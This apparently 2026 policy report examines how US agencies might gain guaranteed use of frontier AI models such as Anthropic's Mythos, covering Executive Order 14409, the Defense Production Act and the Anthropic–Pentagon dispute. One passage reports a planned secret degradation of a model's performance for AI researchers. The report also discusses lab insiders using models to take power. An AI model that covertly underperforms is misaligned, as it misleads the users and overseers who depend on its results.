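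On 14 April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent an email headed "Mythos Model Access" to technology and security chiefs across the Cabinet departments. He wrote that OMB was working on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He promised more information within weeks but did not promise access or give a date for it. Three days later an OMB spokesperson said the office "is not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). That statement is consistent with Barbaccia's email. The word "modified" suggests that agencies might have received something different from the model that Anthropic's staff had been using since February.

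An agency could use Anthropic's Mythos only if Anthropic admitted it to Project Glasswing and the White House allowed the arrangement. The project permitted only defensive cybersecurity work, according to iTnews' *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*. President Trump had ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's products after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of AI. A court blocked the ban in March, but the litigation continued.

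An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* said that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic and that every department except the Pentagon wanted to. The Departments of Energy and the Treasury help protect the power grid and the financial system, and they could use Mythos to find where companies and local governments were open to attack. A guarantee would have given these departments a claim on Anthropic, but it wouldn't necessarily have helped them if a president told them not to use the company's models.

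The NSA already had access to Anthropic's Mythos model by 19 April, when Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the agency was using it. One of them said use was spreading within the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations but named only 12, and the NSA was among the unnamed ones. Axios couldn't establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos, but most other recipients were scanning their own systems for flaws.

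Later that month, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and adopt Mythos. It held "table reads" of possible wording with companies, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. The Pentagon could still use Anthropic's Claude models under an older contract, but it wasn't receiving the latest updates. An agency in that position formally keeps its access but falls further behind with each new version.

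### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 3 first requires agencies to develop classified tests of how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but labs can't look up the threshold to check their own models against it. Like the tests the America First Policy Institute relies on, these tests would miss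 a model whose strengths are outside hacking.

The NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while agencies keep the final decision. A mistake would also affect government use, because agencies get no preview of a model that the NSA wrongly places below the threshold.

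The second part of section 3 covers the preview. Officials must design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Developers can choose whether to give access, and because 30 days is a maximum, a lab that offered one day would stay within the terms. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, but one that gets access earlier. The clause doesn't specify whether officials may use the model for work or only test it, or whether they keep access once the other partners have it.

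In return, the White House's order protects developers by making access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these are easy to justify, since a leak from an agency could expose a dangerous model to criminals or a company's secrets to its rivals. The requirement on "use" could restrict the government more than the others do. If a lab negotiated terms that allowed only evaluation, the NSA could have the model for the full 30 days but not be allowed to run it on its own networks.

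Section 2 is more promising for operational use. It gives the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance that help others obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The intended users are federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of essential services such as rural hospitals and community banks. The help is for ongoing use of a model and isn't limited to a month before release. But it covers only cybersecurity, doesn't require labs to supply anything, doesn't specify an amount of use, and depends on money Congress has already provided.

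The last part of section 3 of the order says the section can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This wouldn't rule out guaranteed government use, because Congress could require a lab to let agencies use a model without requiring the lab to get permission before releasing it. But the order doesn't create such a duty. Section 5 also says the order gives no party a right enforceable against the government or "any other person", so an agency couldn't use the order in court to demand a model from a lab.

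The abandoned May draft would have allowed a preview of up to 90 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR, while some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The signed version also gave the Secretary of Commerce a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, said the two texts were otherwise "practically the same".

Under the 14-day preview that the industry preferred, the government's access to Mythos would have started on 24 March, four weeks after Anthropic's staff got the model. A full 90-day preview, even if it had started on the same day as staff use, would have delayed the release to partners by seven weeks, to 25 May. The government can get a longer preview only if it learns of the model earlier or the release is delayed. A right to use models as soon as staff do could give agencies those first weeks without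 delaying the release.

### Control over who else gets a model

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic's models went offline for nineteen days. The bar on licensing didn't prevent this because it limits only how officials may interpret section 3 and doesn't affect their powers under other laws.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch but limited it at the administration's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company also objected to making such a process "the long-term default".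 On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

The request kept GPT-5.6 from most customers for twelve days. It concerned only the launch, so it didn't limit use by OpenAI's own employees, and public accounts don't describe any agency using the model. The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. That seems a fair description of the pressure on OpenAI, but control over launches doesn't give officials access to the models for their own work.

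In July the administration went further and began dictating which companies could have the newest models, according to two people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the companies themselves, through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reports that both partner lists now needed government approval, although the White House described participation as voluntary. Both descriptions may be accurate in a narrow sense. Companies could legally refuse, but they had seen what the government could do to a lab when Anthropic spent nineteen days offline.

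The White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order had called for, the same week. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon worked on it with companies. It collects reports of flaws from across industry, coordinates checks on them, and tells defenders what to fix first. In its July announcement, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving reports and would use frontier AI. Officials confirmed Mythos would be among the models looking for flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

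Gold Eagle is the clearest case of the government putting frontier models to regular use, because it produces a list of repairs. But the White House didn't explain whether agencies would run the models themselves or mainly receive the companies' findings. An agency that runs Mythos can use it to examine a classified network or recheck a suspicious result, while one that receives reports depends on what the company chose to examine.

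The trusted-partner programme gives the administration influence over other organisations' access. De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, complained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had been let in by early August with no published criteria. De Mooy thinks smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that outsiders were confused about how the programme worked.

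The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which a president abuses this discretion by secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the risk matters for a proposal meant to prevent concentrated power, because the same officials would be using the best models and choosing which of their critics could have them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

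### A secret framework and a public pledge

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, but the White House declined to publish it. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they knew roughly what they were being asked to accept. The public had no way to check what officials could do with the models.

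Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports two of the framework's terms. Companies may submit closed models, which they keep on their own systems, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once their developers have released them. The government loses little by leaving open models unrestricted, since agencies need a lab's consent only for closed models.

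De Mooy points out that in the GPT-5.6 episode, nobody outside the process knew when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension or what would happen when time ran out. De Mooy also argues that an executive order can't force companies to hand over models unless an existing law grants that power. The main candidate for such a law is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

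The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, says the unknowns include which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing them with foreign governments.

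On 29 September the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public pledge that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

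The accord asks each company for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. A company team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, but it notes that governments may later turn its measures into law.

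None of the four layers gives an agency a model to use. They are also a weak check on a lab's leaders. The accord lists cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally. A chief executive could use an obedient model to gain political power in a way that involves none of these dangers. The outside auditor might notice, but it reports to a committee of the company's own board.

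The debate in Washington continued in October, mostly about regulation and testing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry in a speech covered by Starks (2026) in *National cyber director*. Two weeks later, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed the administration for federal safety standards and more rigorous tests, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. They also wanted agencies to use more AI for defence, which agencies can do only as far as the labs' terms allow.

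### What the labs and Congress have proposed

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes federal rules based on state safety laws, a stronger CAISI, and a wider plan to prepare society for AI's dangers. The White House put the NSA in charge of assessing models, but OpenAI wants the civilian scientists at CAISI to do it, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out.

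Labs would have to submit models to CAISI before release, but CAISI couldn't block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the evaluation ran past its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would bind labs only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Khan describes the blueprint's core demands on companies as evaluation, audits and reporting. Officials would learn more about a model through these measures, but they wouldn't be entitled to work with it.

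Anthropic published a stricter plan eight days later. According to Khan, it proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. This would give officials far more power than OpenAI's plan, but only the power to stop deployment. That power could widen the access gap unless "deployment" included internal use.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

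The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with internal use more directly than the order does. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan would have to explain how the developer uses its risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. A third party would audit compliance every year. These requirements could give officials some idea of how a developer governs its unreleased models, but they wouldn't give agencies a right to use those models.

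The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of what worries people about lab insiders. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in certain harmful ways, or escaped control. A lab leader who used a model's political advice to take over a ministry without violence would probably meet none of these conditions. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the bill isn't designed to police officials' use of AI.

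The House of Representatives bill's coverage could shrink over time. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later rounds of training. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation, but the provision for updating it doesn't mention lowering it. De Mooy warns that such thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve, because labs learn to get the same abilities from less computing. If a model below the threshold became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

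The penalties, however, are serious. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that violating an emergency order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, and that wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Some members of Congress are evidently willing to back rules for labs with heavy penalties, and Congress could use similar penalties to enforce a guarantee of government use.

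### How close are these arrangements to a guarantee?

The table compares the main arrangements by what triggers the government's access, who gets the model, how much they can use it and whether anyone can enforce the terms.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Recipient | Quantity | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA use of Mythos | Anthropic's consent | NSA, possibly other defence bodies | Not public | No known right to continued use |
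| Preview under the June order | A planned release to trusted partners | Federal government, with no user agencies named | Up to 30 days, with no amount of use set | Voluntary for labs |
| Help with access under the June order | Directives from Homeland Security | Agencies, states, localities and essential services | None set | Binds officials, not labs |
| Gold Eagle | A joint programme, already running | Unclear who runs the models | Not public | Voluntary for companies |
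| September accord | None | No agency | None | "Morally binding" |
| FRONTIER Act's audit rules | A developer's size and training compute | Auditors, who check compliance | None for agencies' own work | Law, if Congress passes it |

The NSA's use of Mythos comes closest in substance to guaranteed access, because the agency could use a withheld model. But that access depends on one company's goodwill. The June order covers more companies, but participation is voluntary, and a participating lab could wait until shortly before release to provide access.

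A guarantee would need an earlier trigger, named recipients, a minimum amount of use and a requirement that the lab provide it. The President could name the agencies and ask Congress to fund the agencies' use of the models. Congress would probably have to impose the requirement on labs, unless an existing law such as the Defense Production Act could support it.

The administration's informal pressure worked on OpenAI, which wanted to sell its model. It might not work on company leaders who planned to keep a model for themselves, because they wouldn't ask for permission to launch it. Officials could still threaten the company's other products, but only if they knew that the secret model existed.

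## What precedents are there for guaranteed government use of private technology?

The US government has several ways to get privately made technology ahead of other customers. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require companies to fill its orders first. Emergency officials get priority on telephone networks, and airlines promise aircraft to the military. For decades, nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers received some of the world's fastest computers before anyone else.

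Advocates of government access to AI have made little use of this history. Only the Defense Production Act comes up regularly in arguments about AI, and early suggestions for using it concerned hardware. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) gives the examples of priority access to chips and cloud computing. The comparisons with telephones, airliners and supercomputers are this report's own.

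### How a rated order jumps the queue

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, with steel and tanks in mind. Its first title lets the President require companies, even in peacetime, to accept orders that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to fill them before other orders. The Commerce Department runs the system. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*, Commerce lets the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, put priority ratings on their own orders.

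Suppose the Defense Department wants a large block of inference, starting on 1 March, on a model that a lab already sells, but other customers have booked all the lab's hardware. If the work belongs to an approved defence programme, the department can send a rated order, which needs a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that it is for national defence. Under the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce (DOC) Step-by-Step Guide* (2025), the lab has 15 working days to reply if the order has the ordinary rating, DO, or 10 if it has the higher rating, DX. The lab can't reject the order on the grounds that its hardware is busy with unrated orders, so it must postpone some of its other customers' work. A DX order would displace DO orders too.

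The government pays for the goods and services it receives. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance for companies, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), a supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, though it can pass on the extra costs of meeting the delivery date. It must accept rated orders even from customers it has never dealt with. The Defense Production Act also protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays to fill rated ones.

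Rated orders are routine. Baker reported that the Defense Department alone used this part of the Act more than 300,000 times a year. The defence industry association NDIA notes that the vast majority of the department's contracts have a DO rating, while very few programmes get DX. Most of these orders probably don't delay other customers, since a supplier has to reschedule other work only if it would otherwise miss the rated order's delivery date.

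This system of rated orders fits publicly sold AI models quite well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says it moves the government to the front of the queue for the same product everyone else gets, and considers that power well established. The system could also help with hardware, because a company that needs American suppliers to fill a rated order must pass the rating on to them. A lab that rents its computing power might therefore have to send a rated order to its cloud provider.

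But Commerce's guide tells suppliers to move other customers' orders and doesn't mention the supplier's own work. A lab whose chips were busy with its own research could argue that it had no capacity to offer. The government could reply that suppliers have a general duty to schedule their operations to meet the delivery date. The timetable is also slow for AI. If the government had sent Anthropic a DO-rated order for Mythos on 24 February, the day staff got the model, the company could have waited until 17 March just to answer, by which time half of the six weeks before the model's announcement would have passed.

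### Telephones and airliners

The United States gives essential users priority on telephone networks, which fill up with calls in an emergency just as officials most need them. In 1988, the Federal Communications Commission used its powers over telephone companies to set up Telecommunications Service Priority. Under this programme, carriers must install and repair essential lines for enrolled organisations before those of other customers. Hospitals, emergency call centres and military bases can enrol, and they pay the carriers' charges. Two related services give officials' calls priority when landline or mobile networks are congested, though mobile carriers take part voluntarily.

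Officials can use telephone priority services without waiting for a president to declare an emergency. They used them heavily after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. A similar rule for AI would help when a lab's servers were overloaded, because an agency's requests would go first. But officials with telephone priority use the same network as everyone else. The comparison is less apt for AI models that a lab keeps for its own staff, because telephone companies don't keep a much better network for theirs.

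The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1951, relies more on rewards. Airlines pledge aircraft and crews to the military under contracts authorised by federal law, and in return they can compete for its peacetime passenger and cargo business. The head of US Transportation Command can call up the aircraft with the Defense Secretary's approval, in three stages that run from a regional crisis to national mobilisation, and the military pays for the flights.

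The Pentagon activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet three times in the fleet's first seventy years: for the Gulf War in 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. The last activation involved 18 aircraft from six airlines. The fleet exists to provide spare capacity, so long periods without an activation don't mean it has failed, but an AI guarantee would be nearly worthless if agencies used it that rarely.

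The bargain behind the fleet is still a useful precedent. Joining is voluntary, but an airline that has signed can't withdraw its aircraft when the military calls for them. A lab might likewise accept a binding duty to supply its newest models in exchange for government contracts. This would work best with companies that wanted the contracts, because leaders who meant to keep a model for themselves could decline to join.

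### First in line for supercomputers

The early history of supercomputers is closer to the AI proposal, because government agencies wanted general-purpose computing power for their everyday work and often got it first. In 1950 Engineering Research Associates delivered Atlas, a computer it had built for the US Navy's codebreakers. It offered a commercial version the following year. IBM delivered its first Stretch, then the world's fastest computer, to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1961. In 1962 the NSA got Harvest, a one-off machine that combined a Stretch with special codebreaking equipment.

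Los Alamos also received the first Cray-1, in 1976, after competing for it with Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory. Cray Research, a young company with no other machines in use, provided it for a six-month trial. The first buyer was a civilian institution, the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which got its machine in 1977. The Los Alamos machine had no error-correcting memory and had frequent memory errors, and Cray added error correction to later machines. Agencies that used the earliest versions of an AI model would face a similar trade-off between early access and reliability.

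The laboratories and the NSA got the first machines because they had difficult problems, staff who could cope with an unfinished computer, and money they were willing to spend on development. Atlas, Stretch and Harvest all grew out of government contracts. Agencies were first repeatedly over several decades, but no general law entitled them to be, so each time they had to make a deal with a willing seller.

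Companies that sold advanced computers to the government usually had little reason to keep the machines. IBM had little use for a codebreaking computer itself, and Cray Research needed a famous laboratory to use its computer to show that the design worked. But an AI company has a strong reason to keep a new frontier model, because it can use the model to build the next one. It also has many private customers, so the government has lost much of the buying power that once put it first in line.

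### Supply is a different aim from parity

All four arrangements secure something the state needs for a war, an emergency or one of its own missions. The AI proposal also aims to keep the state's capabilities level with the supplier's. The reserve fleet exists to get the military enough aircraft on time, not to stop airline executives from seizing power, because an airline doesn't become a danger to the government by flying its own aircraft.

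This difference limits how much priority helps the government. A rated order puts the government ahead of a company's other customers, which doesn't help if the company isn't selling the product at all. If the company sells an older model while its staff use a better one, the government could always be served first and still fall further behind the company.

A state that wants to stay level with an AI lab needs access to each new model for as long as the lab keeps improving them, including in years without an emergency. A call-up of airliners, by contrast, ends when the crisis does. The supercomputer purchases are the closest precedent for this continuing access, because the weapons laboratories wanted the fastest machine in every generation. But the laboratories were competing with the Soviet Union with the manufacturers' help, rather than trying to keep up with the manufacturers themselves.

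### Could a rated order reach a model that a lab doesn't sell?

Commerce's rules contain two exceptions that a lab could use to refuse a rated order for a model only its own staff had used. The text in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* lets a supplier refuse a rated order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A supplier can also refuse to provide an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.

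The own-use exception weakens if a lab has sold some of what it makes. The lab must then accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold in the past two years, or up to the same share of its production, whichever is greater. If outside customers had bought a twentieth of the work a model did, the government could presumably claim at least another twentieth. Lawyers could argue over whether a limited release like Project Glasswing counts as selling. The exception protects a lab most when it shares its model with nobody, which is also when a check on insiders would matter most.

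These exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could try to overrule a refusal. It is harder to say whether the Act itself allows this. Most of the recent analysis dates from February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. That dispute was about restrictions on a model the company already sold, so it is only indirectly relevant to an unreleased model.

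The government's best argument is the wording of the Act, which lets the President require "any persons he finds to be capable of their performance" to accept priority orders. A lab that runs a model for its own staff every day is plainly capable of running it for an agency. Rozenshtein notes that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, think the government can even use the Act to force companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. An unreleased model is an easier case, because the lab has already made it.

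The Act also gives the President a broader power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President considers necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this language arguably favours the government in a dispute over terms of use. Under eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, Commerce can use allocation orders when priority orders can't secure enough of a service for national defence. Officials could argue that a lab's lawful refusal of a rated order meets this condition. But the government has barely used this power since the Korean War. The Act also requires a finding that a material is scarce and essential to defence before the government can use the power to control the material's general distribution in the civilian market. A lab would struggle to use this requirement to protect a model that has no civilian market.

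Baker takes the narrower view of what companies must accept, arguing that if Congress had meant to make them accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly. Courts may well agree, because under the major questions doctrine the Supreme Court is sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. Rozenshtein thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. Baker's view also has support in Commerce's answers to companies, where the department concedes that it "cannot compel a company to produce an item that it does not supply".

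That concession came in reply to a question about a raw material whose maker had changed its specifications. Commerce wouldn't say in general whether the old and new versions were the same item. The same question would arise if an agency ordered a model without safeguards. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model offered on different terms does, and that forced retraining would raise unsettled free speech questions. But a lab wouldn't need to retrain a model if it already had a helpful-only version in house.

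Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that he didn't expect the government to win if Anthropic's case went to court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Courts would have few precedents to rely on, because most of the leading cases on the Act's main powers date from the 1950s.

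An order for a model that lab staff already use would have a stronger legal basis than an order to build a model, but a much weaker basis than an order for a model already sold to the public. The government might still get the model without a final court ruling. Refusing to comply can be a crime, so Bullock expects a company to obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. Baker observes that simply having a power available can sometimes give officials enough leverage in negotiations.

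Another part of the Act lets the government survey companies and, if necessary, subpoena their records, which could help officials learn about unreleased models. President Biden used these powers in a 2023 executive order that made AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Republicans called this overreach, and the order is no longer in force. Reviving the reporting requirement and combining it with rated orders would be the closest thing to a guarantee that a president could attempt without a new law.

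Most of the Act's powers may expire soon, though. They were due to end on 30 September 2026, but in August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted a stopgap spending bill to move the date to 11 December. The President signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A separate House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but limit priority orders to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved this bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, and that the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, so the limit might not stop a determined president, but it would make the Act a poor basis for routine government use of every new model.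 Congress could instead use the renewal to give agencies an explicit right to order models that labs keep for themselves.

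## What terms would a guarantee have to set?

If Congress gave agencies a right to use models that labs keep for themselves but set no terms, the labs would decide how useful the right was. A lab could legally supply a heavily filtered copy, limit it to a few hundred requests a day and charge whatever it liked.

### The version and its updates

A lab may have several versions of one model at once: a public one, a less restricted one for trusted partners, the one its staff use, and perhaps a helpful-only one with no safeguards. A law that guaranteed "access to the model" would let the lab choose which version to provide.

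Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how much this choice matters. When the company released it in June 2026, questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to a less capable model, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic also planned to secretly make Fable perform worse for people developing frontier AI, but later backed down. An agency with the released version couldn't have used Fable at full strength to secure its networks. If its investigators had searched a lab's training code for signs of tampering, the secret restriction might have weakened their results without their knowledge.

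The law could avoid this by guaranteeing agencies the most capable version that any of the lab's staff use for similar work, with no extra safeguards. The guarantee should also cover the "harness", the software that lets a model carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). An agency with the lab's best model but a poor harness could still be well behind the lab's staff.

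But some refusals are worth keeping. Forethought thinks models in government should refuse to help overthrow a civilian government, though it admits such a rule is hard to write without making them refuse legitimate work too. A guarantee that requires this refusal should also require it of the lab's internal copies, since lab insiders could attempt a coup as well.

Inspectors would need a way to check that the agency's version matches the lab's. They could run the same tasks on both and compare the results, without telling the lab which of the agency's requests were tests.

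Agencies should get each new version when the lab's own staff do, so that they don't fall behind as the Pentagon did with Claude. They should also be able to keep the old version for a few months. Otherwise, a lab could withdraw a version that an agency had tested and built into its systems.

### Volume and price

Without a minimum volume, a lab could meet its obligation by answering only a few government requests. The law could set the minimum as a number of users, a share of the lab's own use or, most directly, a quota of computing power. It should also specify whose requests wait when the lab's servers are full.

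The White House order of June 2026 doesn't mention a price. Under the rule for priority-rated orders, a supplier can't charge the government more than it charges for a comparable order, but that is little help with a model that nobody else can buy. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment of its research. A lab can afford that for a few evaluators, but if it had to serve thousands of officials for free, it would have a strong reason to ration their use. The US Constitution also requires fair payment when the government takes private property for public use, so a law that provided no payment would invite a lawsuit.

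Paying the lab's running costs plus a fixed margin seems more reasonable. Labs would object that chips running an agency's work can't run their own research, which may be worth far more than the cost of the chips and electricity. They would have a point, but a price based on the value of lost research could be more than any agency could afford. An independent arbitrator could settle the price, as long as the lab had to keep supplying the model in the meantime.

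### Permitted uses: Anthropic against the Pentagon

Labs and agencies are most likely to fight over what agencies may do with a model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks later broke down over how the military could use Claude in classified settings. Anthropic insisted on banning Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person deciding to fire. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

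Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told Congress that Amodei "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*).

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the White House budget office issued a directive to the same effect. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. That label, which the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The threat and the label were hard to reconcile, because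 the first implied that the military had to have Claude and the second that it couldn't use Claude safely.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

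On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter the model to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

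Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems under the designation that survived.

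The dispute shows that a lab can limit what the state does with its model by contract. Axios reported that in April the Pentagon was still using Claude under older terms that both sides thought too restrictive. OpenAI and Google accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work, though both say their agreements respect the limits Anthropic wanted. If a guarantee left permitted uses to contracts, a lab could defeat the guarantee's purpose, for example by forbidding investigators to use the model to examine AI companies. Even the terms of Project Glasswing, which allowed only defensive cybersecurity, would have ruled out that use.

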